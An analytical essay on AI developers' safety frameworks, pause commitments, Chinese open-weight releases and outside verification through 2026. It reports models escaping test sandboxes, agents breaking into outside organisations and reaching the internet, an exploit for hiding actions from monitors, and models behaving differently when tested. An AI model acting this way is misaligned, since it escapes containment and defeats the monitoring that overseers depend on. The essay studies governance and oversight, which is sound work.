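Developers may also fail to copy a practice that requires few resources. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* discusses a developer that had judged an open-weight release safe under its own framework. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. They may have run some privately, but they evidently saw no need to publish them.

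A rival that does follow may copy only what outsiders can see. Two companies can publish similar frameworks and apply them with very different rigour, but the game only lets a company be careful or fast. If others have only a one in four chance of catching a company that is careful only on paper, a penalty of 4 becomes an average penalty of 1, which is no longer enough to make real caution the better choice.

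Older industries have had mixed success with this problem. Askell and colleagues contrast Responsible Care, a programme run by American chemical companies, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which nuclear operators inspect plants and share good practice. Experts generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor it and impose sanctions. If that is the reason, AI developers cannot expect a shared document to work as well without similar oversight.

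### How far behind Chinese and open-weight developers are

Even if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sincerely copied each other's caution, that would leave out many capable developers. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on the national-security risks of Chinese AI, counted at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable models that they release with open weights. Some Western companies, such as Mistral, also publish weights, and Chinese companies sometimes keep theirs private.

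Estimates of the gap vary with who makes them and what they measure. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that leading Chinese founders put China about two years behind because it has less computing power. Yet Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3 took first place on a prominent leaderboard for front-end coding within a day of its release in July 2026, displacing Claude Fable 5. No Chinese model had done this before, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). One leaderboard for building web pages is weak evidence of ability in biology or automated research, but it shows that a general lag of many months can disappear on a particular task.

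A model can be dangerous without being the most advanced. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. It also reports that Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, although the model did not try to break into other companies' websites. Chinese developers thus face the same problems of misuse and containment as their American rivals.

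The lag determines how much a frontier developer can achieve alone. Suppose it restricts a model that is very good at finding software flaws, and an equally good open-weight model appears nine months later. The restriction has given defenders nine months to repair their systems. The same delay is worth less for biological weapons, because societies cannot patch people's immune systems and may need many years to build better defences. However, a frontier developer's caution helps immediately against harm from its own misaligned model, whatever companies further back are doing.

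### Pledges and published tests in China

Chinese developers were largely absent from the first international pledges. Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, noted that Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier company to sign the Seoul commitments. MiniMax and 01.AI had also signed by December 2025, but none of the twelve frameworks METR listed that month came from a Chinese company.

In December 2024, China's AI Industry Alliance published safety commitments signed by 17 companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, these closely mirrored the Seoul commitments. The record of the alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) describes promises on safety teams, rigorous testing, data protection, secure infrastructure, transparency and research.

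The alliance's text resembled the Seoul commitments but initially lacked a specific item on frontier risks. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute that runs the alliance's secretariat, presented an expanded version at a Shanghai conference in July 2025. CAICT's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) added frontier risks and international cooperation, and the institute planned to follow up with disclosures and testing. Thirteen Chinese companies signed separate commitments on AI agents, according to *AI Safety in China #26*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore.

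Published test results remained rare. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and found safety results for only 31. Just nine of those had results available at or before launch. No major Chinese developer had published tests of a frontier text model that covered all three of cyberattacks, biology and loss of control.

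The 3.6% figure probably overstates the gap with America. It covers releases going back to 2021, and SemiAnalysis gave no equivalent figure for American companies, which publish system cards mainly for major models. Chinese companies may also have tested models without publishing the results. The absence of published tests for a broad range of dangerous capabilities is stronger evidence of a gap, since leading American developers had been publishing such tests for several years. By that measure, Chinese companies had adopted the pledge without publishing the tests that would let others check whether they were keeping it.

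### Signs of change in late 2026

In October 2026, Moonshot announced that it had deliberately limited the hacking ability of its new open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company had removed cyber-related material from the model's training data and reinforcement learning environments. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal cyber test, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor. Nobody outside the company had verified the scores.

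Other developers took similar steps. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model, and that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Zhipu, now Z.AI, reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws before publishing its weights in August, though the model still built working exploits in Epoch AI's Firefox test.

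DeepSeek went further on 3 December by publishing a summary of its risk policy. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) lists four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, the company assigns an unreleased model to one of three levels:

- **L1:** less capable than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can release the weights after a safety assessment.
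- **L2:** at least as capable as the strongest open-weight model, but below the best models available through controlled services. DeepSeek must do further analysis and reduce the risks.
- **L3:** as capable as the best models of any kind, or more so. DeepSeek can publish the weights only if the remaining risk is well below its limits.

A new ethics committee must approve the release of weights for L2 and L3 models. It has at least seven members from management and teams such as security, law and product development, and may invite outside experts. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, adds that DeepSeek will test models intended for open release as downloaders will run them, without the filters it uses on its own service. Liu also doubts whether AI companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

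Much of the pressure in these cases probably came from Beijing, even though they look like the spread of a norm. The week before Moonshot's announcement, China had proposed export controls on AI tools for cyberattacks. The draft alone cannot explain Moonshot's choice, since the company must have selected its training data earlier, but there had been other signals. In August, Cheung and Wang had described a plan taking shape under which developers could freely release basic models, would face a security review for frontier models, and would have to keep the most sensitive ones within China. DeepSeek's three levels follow a similar logic.

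Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese frontier companies generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules rather than as their own research priority. The state also supplies much of the common vocabulary. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from a national standards committee, includes principles for grading risks and a framework for managing agents. SemiAnalysis noted that the TC260 framework imposes no duties tied to a model's capability, but Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reported that officials were drafting a compulsory safety standard for agents.

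American companies may therefore influence their Chinese competitors mainly by changing what Chinese officials consider reasonable, but those officials are hard to persuade. When Amodei, Altman and Musk called for slower development in September, the state-owned China Daily dismissed their appeals as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Beijing also has reasons to favour open weights. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* argues that open-weight models have put Chinese technology into workflows around the world and may have won China goodwill.

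Another weakness of the new Chinese rules is that they partly measure danger against what rivals have released. Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Read literally, this would still allow Moonshot to give everyone an ability that Anthropic reserves for verified organisations. Under DeepSeek's rules, a model that counts as L2 today, and so needs the committee's approval, becomes L1 as soon as another company publishes a stronger open model. If several developers used the same method, each could release a slightly stronger model than the others and lower the requirements for everyone's next release, without any of them deciding that the total increase in risk was acceptable.

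## Promises made alone and promises that depend on rivals

A developer that fears losing ground to less careful rivals can make its safety promises depend on what those rivals do. Suppose it promises not to train models above some threshold until it can protect their weights from foreign spies. If the promise is unconditional, it holds whatever anyone else does. An escape clause would release the developer once a rival approached the same threshold without the same protection. The developer can also make a promise that takes effect only once its rivals have joined.

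In the two-developer race game, each company gets 3 if both are careful and 2 if both are fast. If only one is fast, it gets 4 and the careful one gets 1. If A promises unconditionally to be careful, B can go fast and collect 4 for as long as the race lasts. If A's promise has an escape clause that lets A speed up when B does, B gets 4 only until A notices and speeds up. Over ten equal periods, if A speeds up after two, B collects 24 (2 × 4 + 8 × 2), compared with 30 if both stay careful throughout. So an escape clause can deter B as well as excuse A for speeding up. It deters B only if B knows about it and trusts A not to use it on a pretext.

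### Escape clauses before 2026

When METR proposed responsible scaling policies in 2023, it suggested that companies include some flexibility of this kind. A company could keep scaling if its rivals' progress had become too dangerous and every other remedy had failed. But it would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause, and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

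Under Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, quotes the policy's example of "a clearly bad actor" scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to stop it. The second version, from October 2024, made the exception much broader. It applied if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, so an ordinary competitor with weaker security would qualify. Anthropic promised that in such a case it would also invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

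OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), the company reserved the right to change its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This trigger is easier to check than Anthropic's, because outsiders can see a release but can only guess whether a company is about to pass a threshold. OpenAI also said it would keep its own safeguards at "a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the rival's, which is a weak assurance if the rival has hardly any safeguards.

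Neither company is known to have used its clause, but the clauses made the industry's best-known promises conditional well before 2026. Anthropic kept its condition in a footnote while describing the policy as a public commitment.

### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic completely rewrote its policy. It removed its broad promise to stop if adequate safeguards were missing. It also dropped a requirement to produce an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level, which would have applied once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Protecting weights against theft by states (RAND's level 4) changed from a requirement for Anthropic's own future models to a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of risks, along with references to cyber operations,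 and Williams and Freund found no explanation for this in the policy.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It promises to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections on models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. It also kept an anonymous channel for staff to report violations and a yearly outside review of whether it had followed its main procedures. However, Williams and Freund point out that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not meet even these commitments.

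For stronger safeguards, Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it could lower if rivals did less. It now starts from a lower standard and will raise it if rivals do more, or if it has a clear lead. Both rules depend on what rivals do, but they give different results when Anthropic doesn't know what rivals are doing. That is usually the case, because a company can rarely see how a competitor protects its weights or what its unreleased models can do. Anthropic used to need some evidence about a rival before it could relax its standard, whereas now a lack of evidence leaves the lower standard in place.

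Under a separate clause, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and can match them at comparable cost. Williams and Freund welcome this as support for a race to the top, and it could well spread cheap improvements such as better filters. It would do little to spread safeguards that are much more expensive than Anthropic's own or that the rival keeps secret.

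Anthropic introduced two documents to make up for what it had removed. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal in the announcement was to find a way to attack its own systems, probably with much automation, that would outperform the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. Another was to keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by employees or models. The company grades its own progress. It says the goals are not hard commitments, but that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it.

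The other document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Unlike a system card, it covers all the company's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly more risk. In it, Anthropic must judge how dangerous the whole situation is, explain why it went ahead, and say where its safeguards fall short of what it recommends to the industry. Anthropic could announce under this system that the industry was running an unacceptable risk and still continue developing models.

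Anthropic soon revised the policy, and it logs the revisions publicly. Version 3.1, on 2 April, stated that the company remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it. By then, Anthropic had achieved two Roadmap goals, just over five weeks after publishing them. One was to launch some ambitious security research projects. Launching projects is a modest goal, so Anthropic sensibly replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects themselves. Version 3.2, on 29 April, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3, on 26 May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and version 3.4 came in July. The spring revisions improved oversight somewhat, but Anthropic did not restore the promise to pause.

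### The argument for promising less

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it at length, and his reasons overlap with the company's. Together they come to roughly this:

1. The risk of catastrophe depends on what all frontier developers do, so one company's restraint removes only part of it.
2. A company that stops while others continue will fall behind, and less responsible developers may take the lead.
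3. The strongest safeguards in the old policy could take one company years to build, if it could build them at all.
4. Tests will probably not prove that a model is dangerous at the moment when the company has to stop, so its pause will persuade few outsiders.
5. A company that must stop on reaching a threshold has a strong incentive to decide that it has not reached it.

They conclude that a company should promise only what it is prepared to do alone, and should say separately what the whole industry would need to do.

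Premises 3 and 4 are well supported by Anthropic's experience with ambiguous tests and RAND's view of what security is currently possible. Premise 2 is weaker. How far a company falls behind depends on how long it stops, and a pause of a few weeks would set it back much less than the years Karnofsky had in mind. The premise also assumes that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier. That may be true, but every developer can believe this about itself, and if they all act on it, none of them will stop.

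The fifth premise is that a strict rule can make a company less honest. Anthropic had faced this choice with Claude Opus 4.6 two weeks before the rewrite. Karnofsky did not think the company's decision was unreasonable, but he described enormous pressure to find that its models lacked the relevant abilities. His account deserves some weight because this is awkward for someone in his position to say about his employer.

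But if insiders have too much at stake to judge a threshold honestly, that is an equally good reason to have someone without a stake judge it. Anthropic instead made honest judgment easier by removing the consequence, and mostly left the judgment with its own executives. It argues that no well-established organisations exist to do broader reviews. Williams and Freund reply that the company could help create some, for instance by committing in advance to work with them.

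Karnofsky also denies that developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks that some companies not far behind the frontier would see a rival's pause purely as an opportunity. Any company in a prisoner's dilemma is tempted to exploit a careful rival, so his claim must be that these companies would rather race than have everyone be careful. In the game, their payoff from joint caution would be below 2. If he is right about even one important rival, only outside pressure will win that company over, not a promise of any form.

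### What critics think Anthropic lost

Part of the complaint about trust is that many people had understood the policy as binding Anthropic to stop, and the company had not corrected them. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for this impression, but pointed out that it had always been able to revise the policy and that anyone could read the escape clause. That is a fair answer to the charge of breaking a contract, but a weaker one to people who relied on what they took to be a promise and now have reason to discount the next one. The damage could also spread to promises that depend on rivals, because a competitor will not join an arrangement with a company it expects to revise the terms.

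Williams and Freund argue that a pause would also have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed others to act, whereas a Risk Report that finds unacceptable risk and still justifies deployment will not get the same reaction. Karnofsky thought that in the politics of early 2026, a lone pause over ambiguous evidence would instead make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He added that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. The reaction to a pause depends on what prompts it. Others may well ignore a company that stops over a disputed biology test, but one that stops because its agents have just broken into another firm is much harder to dismiss.

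Other developers, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, might also treat the change as permission to drop their own promises to stop, without adopting Roadmaps or Risk Reports in exchange. However, Anthropic did not introduce the idea that competition can excuse weaker safeguards, since OpenAI had written its clause on rivals ten months before version 3.0. OpenAI then announced tighter safety rules in August 2026. One company's conduct is limited evidence, but so far it doesn't support this fear.

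The worry about marginal risk is more fundamental, because it would apply even if every developer were honest. Marginal-risk reasoning is sensible for a single release. If anyone can already download a model that is equally good at finding software flaws, withholding another one protects almost nobody and deprives legitimate users. But small increases in risk compound over many releases. Suppose the existing models create a 1% chance of catastrophe, and every developer will release a model that raises the current risk by no more than a tenth. After ten releases, the chance can reach about 2.6% (1% × 1.1¹⁰). Each release passed the test, but nobody decided that 2.6% was acceptable. Chinese developers' rules that compare a new model with the strongest open one have the same defect.

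Anthropic responds to this by requiring Risk Reports to state the overall risk as well as the marginal risk, so readers would see the total rising. The board and the Trust must also approve any decision to go ahead that rests partly on marginal risk. These steps make a ratchet more visible but don't stop it, because the policy sets no level of total risk at which Anthropic would refuse to add more. The old escape clause was no better in this respect. Williams and Freund think using it would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that its additional risk was small even when it wasn't.

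Their verdict is mixed. At first they disliked the new policy, mainly because they thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it more closely, because they came to value the openness that the Roadmap and Risk Reports would bring. They were also less worried than others about losing the commitment, partly because they had already thought a pause unlikely. They would rather Anthropic openly abandon a promise than leave in place one it would not carry out. But they think it could have made more promises that do not depend on anyone else, such as a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals. They also think that if Anthropic sees the underlying problem as one of collective action, it should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation. This seems right, because a company that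 says it cannot be careful alone is giving a strong argument for rules that apply to everyone.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

Karnofsky doubted that a policy like this would lead any frontier company to pause or slow down significantly on its own. Within six months of the rewrite, OpenAI had stopped much of its work.

OpenAI first halted work straight after the Hugging Face incident, stopping research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each workload to decide which could safely resume. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The largest planned run was also on hold until 28 August, while the company used smaller runs to look for evidence that the models were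 aligned. A significant number of Astra workloads would wait until engineers had moved them to more secure systems.

This affected much more than one training run. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said the company had paused 25% of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, as saying that work which did not meet the new requirements would wait for "as long as it takes".

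According to Axios, Anthropic first responded that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. On 31 August, however, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had admitted that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests.

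OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and resumed on 1 October, 11 days later. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that during the pause the company set teams of agents to break out of its restricted environments. The agents used previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws before resuming. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. Both said they had not verified the company's repairs, according to The Straits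 Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

So the unqualified claim that no developer will stop alone is false. OpenAI's August announcement did not make the pause depend on anyone else, although the company might have tried to use its clause on rivals as an excuse. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in September that companies need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law to act, as The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reported. He also wrote that pacing does not mean stopping, and the pauses fit that description. Eleven days is only 3% of a year, and nobody has yet tested whether a company would stop alone for the year or more that Karnofsky thought the old policy might require.

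The pauses are also limited as evidence of voluntary restraint, because each company had its own reasons to stop. Its models had recently got out of their test or training environments, and it could expect more break-ins, more bad publicity and perhaps lawsuits if it carried on unchanged. It therefore had less to gain from going fast, and had reason to stop even if its rivals did not. A company would have less self-interest in pausing over a model that might help a stranger make a weapon, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Anthropic's later delay in pre-training is better evidence of voluntary restraint, since the company said that no incident had prompted it.

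Defenders of version 3.0 can point out that Anthropic paused twice without a rule requiring it to, while critics can cite OpenAI, where a written threshold contributed to the August slowdown. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks. On 7 August, when it decided that it could not rule this out, it added a requirement to monitor all use of Astra with tools. The threshold probably made that step faster and harder to avoid, but we cannot know what OpenAI would have done without it so soon after the break-in.

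### A promise that binds only when a rival signs

The third form of promise is meant to remove the disadvantage of being careful alone. Suppose A and B can each sign the statement "I will be careful, provided that the other company has signed this too." If A signs and B does not, neither has to be careful, so both race and get 2 each, as they would have anyway. If both sign, both are careful and get 3 each. Signing can therefore help A but cannot hurt it, so A does not need to trust B to sign.

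The wording matters because a promise to match rivals works differently from one triggered by their signatures. If companies A and B each promise to be as careful as the other, both can keep their word while racing forever, each waiting for the other to slow down first. Anthropic's clause on matching rivals has this weakness if everyone copies it. A promise triggered by signatures avoids the problem because it binds both companies at the same moment, so neither has to go first.

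Signing is cheap, but keeping the promise is another matter, because a company that signs and secretly goes fast gets 4. Suppose that the other company discovers the cheating with probability *d*, and that both then go back to racing and get 2. On average the cheat gets:

4(1 − *d*) + 2*d* = 4 − 2*d*

The company's payoff is 3 if it is honest and, on average, 4 − 2*d* if it cheats, where *d* is the chance of detection. It therefore gains by cheating only if the chance of detection is below 50%. At exactly 50% the two payoffs are equal, and above that the company does worse by cheating.

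This is less demanding than it might seem, and a penalty lowers the chance of detection needed. If a caught cheat also loses customers, staff or investors worth 2, the average falls to 4 − 4*d*, and a 25% chance of detection is enough. Norms and formal agreements can therefore support each other, because bad publicity that does little to stop everyone from racing can do a lot to deter cheating on an agreement.

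Slow detection has the opposite effect. The calculation above assumes that A discovers the cheating before B has gained anything from it. If A discovers it a quarter of the way through the period that the agreement covers, B gets 4 for that quarter and 2 for the rest. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating then rises from one half to two thirds. If discovery comes halfway through, B breaks even by cheating even when detection is certain. In an industry where a few months can change who leads, an audit that reports once a year would be close to useless as a deterrent.

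The game also leaves out companies that do not want to sign. A developer that expects to win a race may value racing at more than 3, and the companies Karnofsky has in mind would not value joint caution enough to sign. With many companies, the signatories must also decide how many others have to join before the promise takes effect. Requiring every company to join lets any one of them block the agreement, while requiring fewer means accepting some competition from those outside it.

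OpenAI's essay of 30 November went some way towards a promise of this form. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that the company would forgo superintelligence if building it meant losing human control, and that it wants every frontier developer to be willing to promise the same. Nothing OpenAI promised depends on whether the others agree, and it did not say what finding would make it give up superintelligence. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the company also proposed common standards so that careful developers would not be at a disadvantage. To turn this into a conditional promise, OpenAI would have to name the companies that must sign, say what each of them would then stop doing, and give them a way to find out if one of them carried on.

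When a promise depends on rivals, the hardest part may be finding out whether they have kept theirs. Journalists noticed within days that Google had released a model without a card, but the public learned of OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning because OpenAI announced it. If OpenAI had quietly resumed after one week, its rivals would probably not have known.

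## Checking whether developers keep their promises

Outsiders can check whether a developer keeps its promises by reading its published documents or by inspecting the company. Anyone can read the documents, but the developer chooses what goes into them. An inspection can reveal more, but unless a law requires it, the developer must agree to it and usually sets the terms.

### The White House commitments of 2023

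In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by seven AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The signatories promised to:

- have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming);
- share information about risks with governments and each other;
- protect unreleased model weights;
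- reward people who report flaws;
- help the public recognise AI-generated content;
- publish reports on what their models can do and where they fail;
- research risks to society;
- use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The White House set up no way to monitor the companies' voluntary commitments, so Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked them in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Three of these, for example, cover the promise about model weights, and ask whether a company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, a programme to detect disloyal insiders, and limits on which staff can access the weights. For each of the 16 companies, they searched what the company itself had published up to 31 December 2024, excluding leaks and press reports, and gave a point for each indicator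 where they found enough evidence.

OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple scored lowest, with 13%, or four points. These figures come from the preprint, where the average was 53%; it was 52% in the abstract that Wang and colleagues published that October. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and each scored at least 60%.

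Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%. Eleven scored zero, while the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) averaged just over 50%. A zero only means that the researchers found no published evidence, and a company has good reason not to publish how it catches disloyal staff. Some signatories also barely develop models, so the promise hardly suited them.

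The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight headings, public reporting. A company could therefore have kept the other seven promises in full and still scored zero on them, so the scores are a poor test of conduct, though a fair test of openness. Wang and colleagues think it fair to judge companies on what they disclose, because the companies made the promises in public and could disclose more without harming their business or security.

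### How much the safety frameworks commit companies to

A company can also do well on such a test by promising little. OpenAI's 83% would mean less if the promises were easy to keep, and Wang and colleagues found many of them vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation that studies how to manage AI risks, assessed the promises themselves. Their 2025 paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

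The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. They take this to show that companies could do much better now, since at least one company already follows each of these practices. Nobody has shown that one company could adopt them all together, but the details support their view. The gap was widest in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, where the hypothetical company would score 75% against a median of 20%. A developer can appoint a senior risk officer or have internal auditors examine its safety decisions without a scientific breakthrough, yet only Anthropic described such an officer in any detail, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit.

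Risk tolerance was a more basic weakness. In older industries, a company states the greatest risk it will accept as a probability and a severity, such as a one in a million chance per year of an accident that kills a thousand people. All twelve companies scored below 25% on risk tolerance, because they mostly used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company has kept its risk acceptable.

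These scores measure what companies wrote down, and Stelling and colleagues warn that practice may differ. A company that ignored its own detailed document would still score well, and a cautious company would lose points if its document were thin. Companies can also change their promises soon after being scored. Anthropic scored highest, but for a framework that it rewrote in February 2026, when it dropped its broad promise to stop.

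### What scores leave out

Two other scorecards cover more ground but also depend on what companies disclose. One is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which draws partly on a questionnaire and, in the edition that Stelling and colleagues describe, rated companies on 33 indicators in six areas. In the Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (July 2025), OpenAI wrote that the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had tested its models, and that outside testers had received both early and near-final versions of o3. This is useful, and any of the named organisations could contradict it, but it omits how long the testers had and whether OpenAI changed anything because of what they found.

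The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run at Stanford University, rewards disclosure more directly. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the December 2025 edition, gave OpenAI a point for naming the program that collects web pages for training and explaining how website owners can keep it out. The point did not depend on whether the program obeys those owners' instructions. Website owners can check that themselves, because their servers record who visits. For almost all promises about model weights or internal testing, outsiders have no such evidence.

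Even if a company has done what it promised, the promise may not be the reason. Wang and colleagues looked for what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, about six months before any of them signed. A company that began paying people to report flaws in March 2023 could therefore get credit for keeping a promise it had not yet made. Apple, by contrast, signed only five months before the cutoff for evidence, so it had little time to act on its promises.

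The high scores of the Frontier Model Forum's members are ambiguous in the same way. Membership may have encouraged them to keep their word, or companies with large safety teams may be more likely both to join such bodies and to write many documents. A comparison with similar companies that never signed could help separate these explanations, but Wang and colleagues scored only signatories. They suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, saying what they did and whether it differed from what they would have done anyway. A company's own account would not be strong evidence, but critics would have specific claims to dispute.

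Scores also go out of date quickly. Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came less than four months after Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence, so it did not affect Google's score.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, makes a more fundamental objection. When a court uses a secret formula to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, publishing the formula largely solves the secrecy problem. Publishing an AI model's test results helps less when the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, and Rost argues that access to weights and training logs does not fully solve this either. He compared six ways of overseeing AI using only his own ratings, so he offers his conclusions as hypotheses. In his sample, voluntary promises are the weakest arrangement and also cover the most capable models, so he cannot tell whether the weak oversight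 or the models' capability explains the problems. Even so, his objection is a reason to examine how models behave in a developer's ordinary work, which outsiders can do only with much deeper access.

### Levels of access

Outside checks on frontier AI developers began with tests of their models. OpenAI says in *strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported independent tests of early model versions since the launch of GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside assessments of cyberattacks, laboratory planning, deception and long unsupervised tasks. Testers usually send requests to a model over the internet, sometimes with its safeguards removed. They can learn what the model can do, but not how the developer's own staff use it.

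METR got further early in 2026. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each participant, and the participants approved the non-public facts included in the public one. The review covered whole companies rather than single models, but METR still relied on the developers for much of its information.

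An embedded evaluator works inside the company, usually in its offices, and can examine systems as staff use them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. The table compares the four levels.

| Access | What an evaluator can examine | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
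| Public documents | Whatever the developer publishes | Everything else |
| Outside connection to a model | Abilities and behaviour in tests, sometimes before release | Training, monitoring and staff use |
| Private information | Internal models, plus facts the developer supplies | Facts the developer does not supply |
| Embedded | Live systems, logs, code, documents and staff | Anything outside the agreed scope |

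The first embedded assessment took place at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's agents and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. Someone testing a finished model over the internet could not have found them.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI shows how a short deadline limits what an evaluator can learn. Two METR staff and a researcher from another organisation initially had two days on site, later extended to six. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. The three also had far too much material to review themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes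 one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that these agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigation still gave the public its best account of what the agents involved in the incident had done, but evaluators who have to rely on AI for analysis also need time to check its work.

### What chief executives promised in September 2026

On 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did. He argued that outsiders need such evaluators to verify that developers follow their stated safety practices. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give the evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

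Altman's phrase needs some interpretation, because ordinary employees cannot see everything either. Charnock and colleagues propose giving evaluators the same access as staff who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. The developer should also provide any further information evaluators ask for, unless it has a specific reason to refuse and explains it. This standard is sensible because it ties access to the task. An evaluator studying whether monitors catch misbehaving agents would see the monitors' code and alerts, but would have no automatic right to see the company's sales plans.

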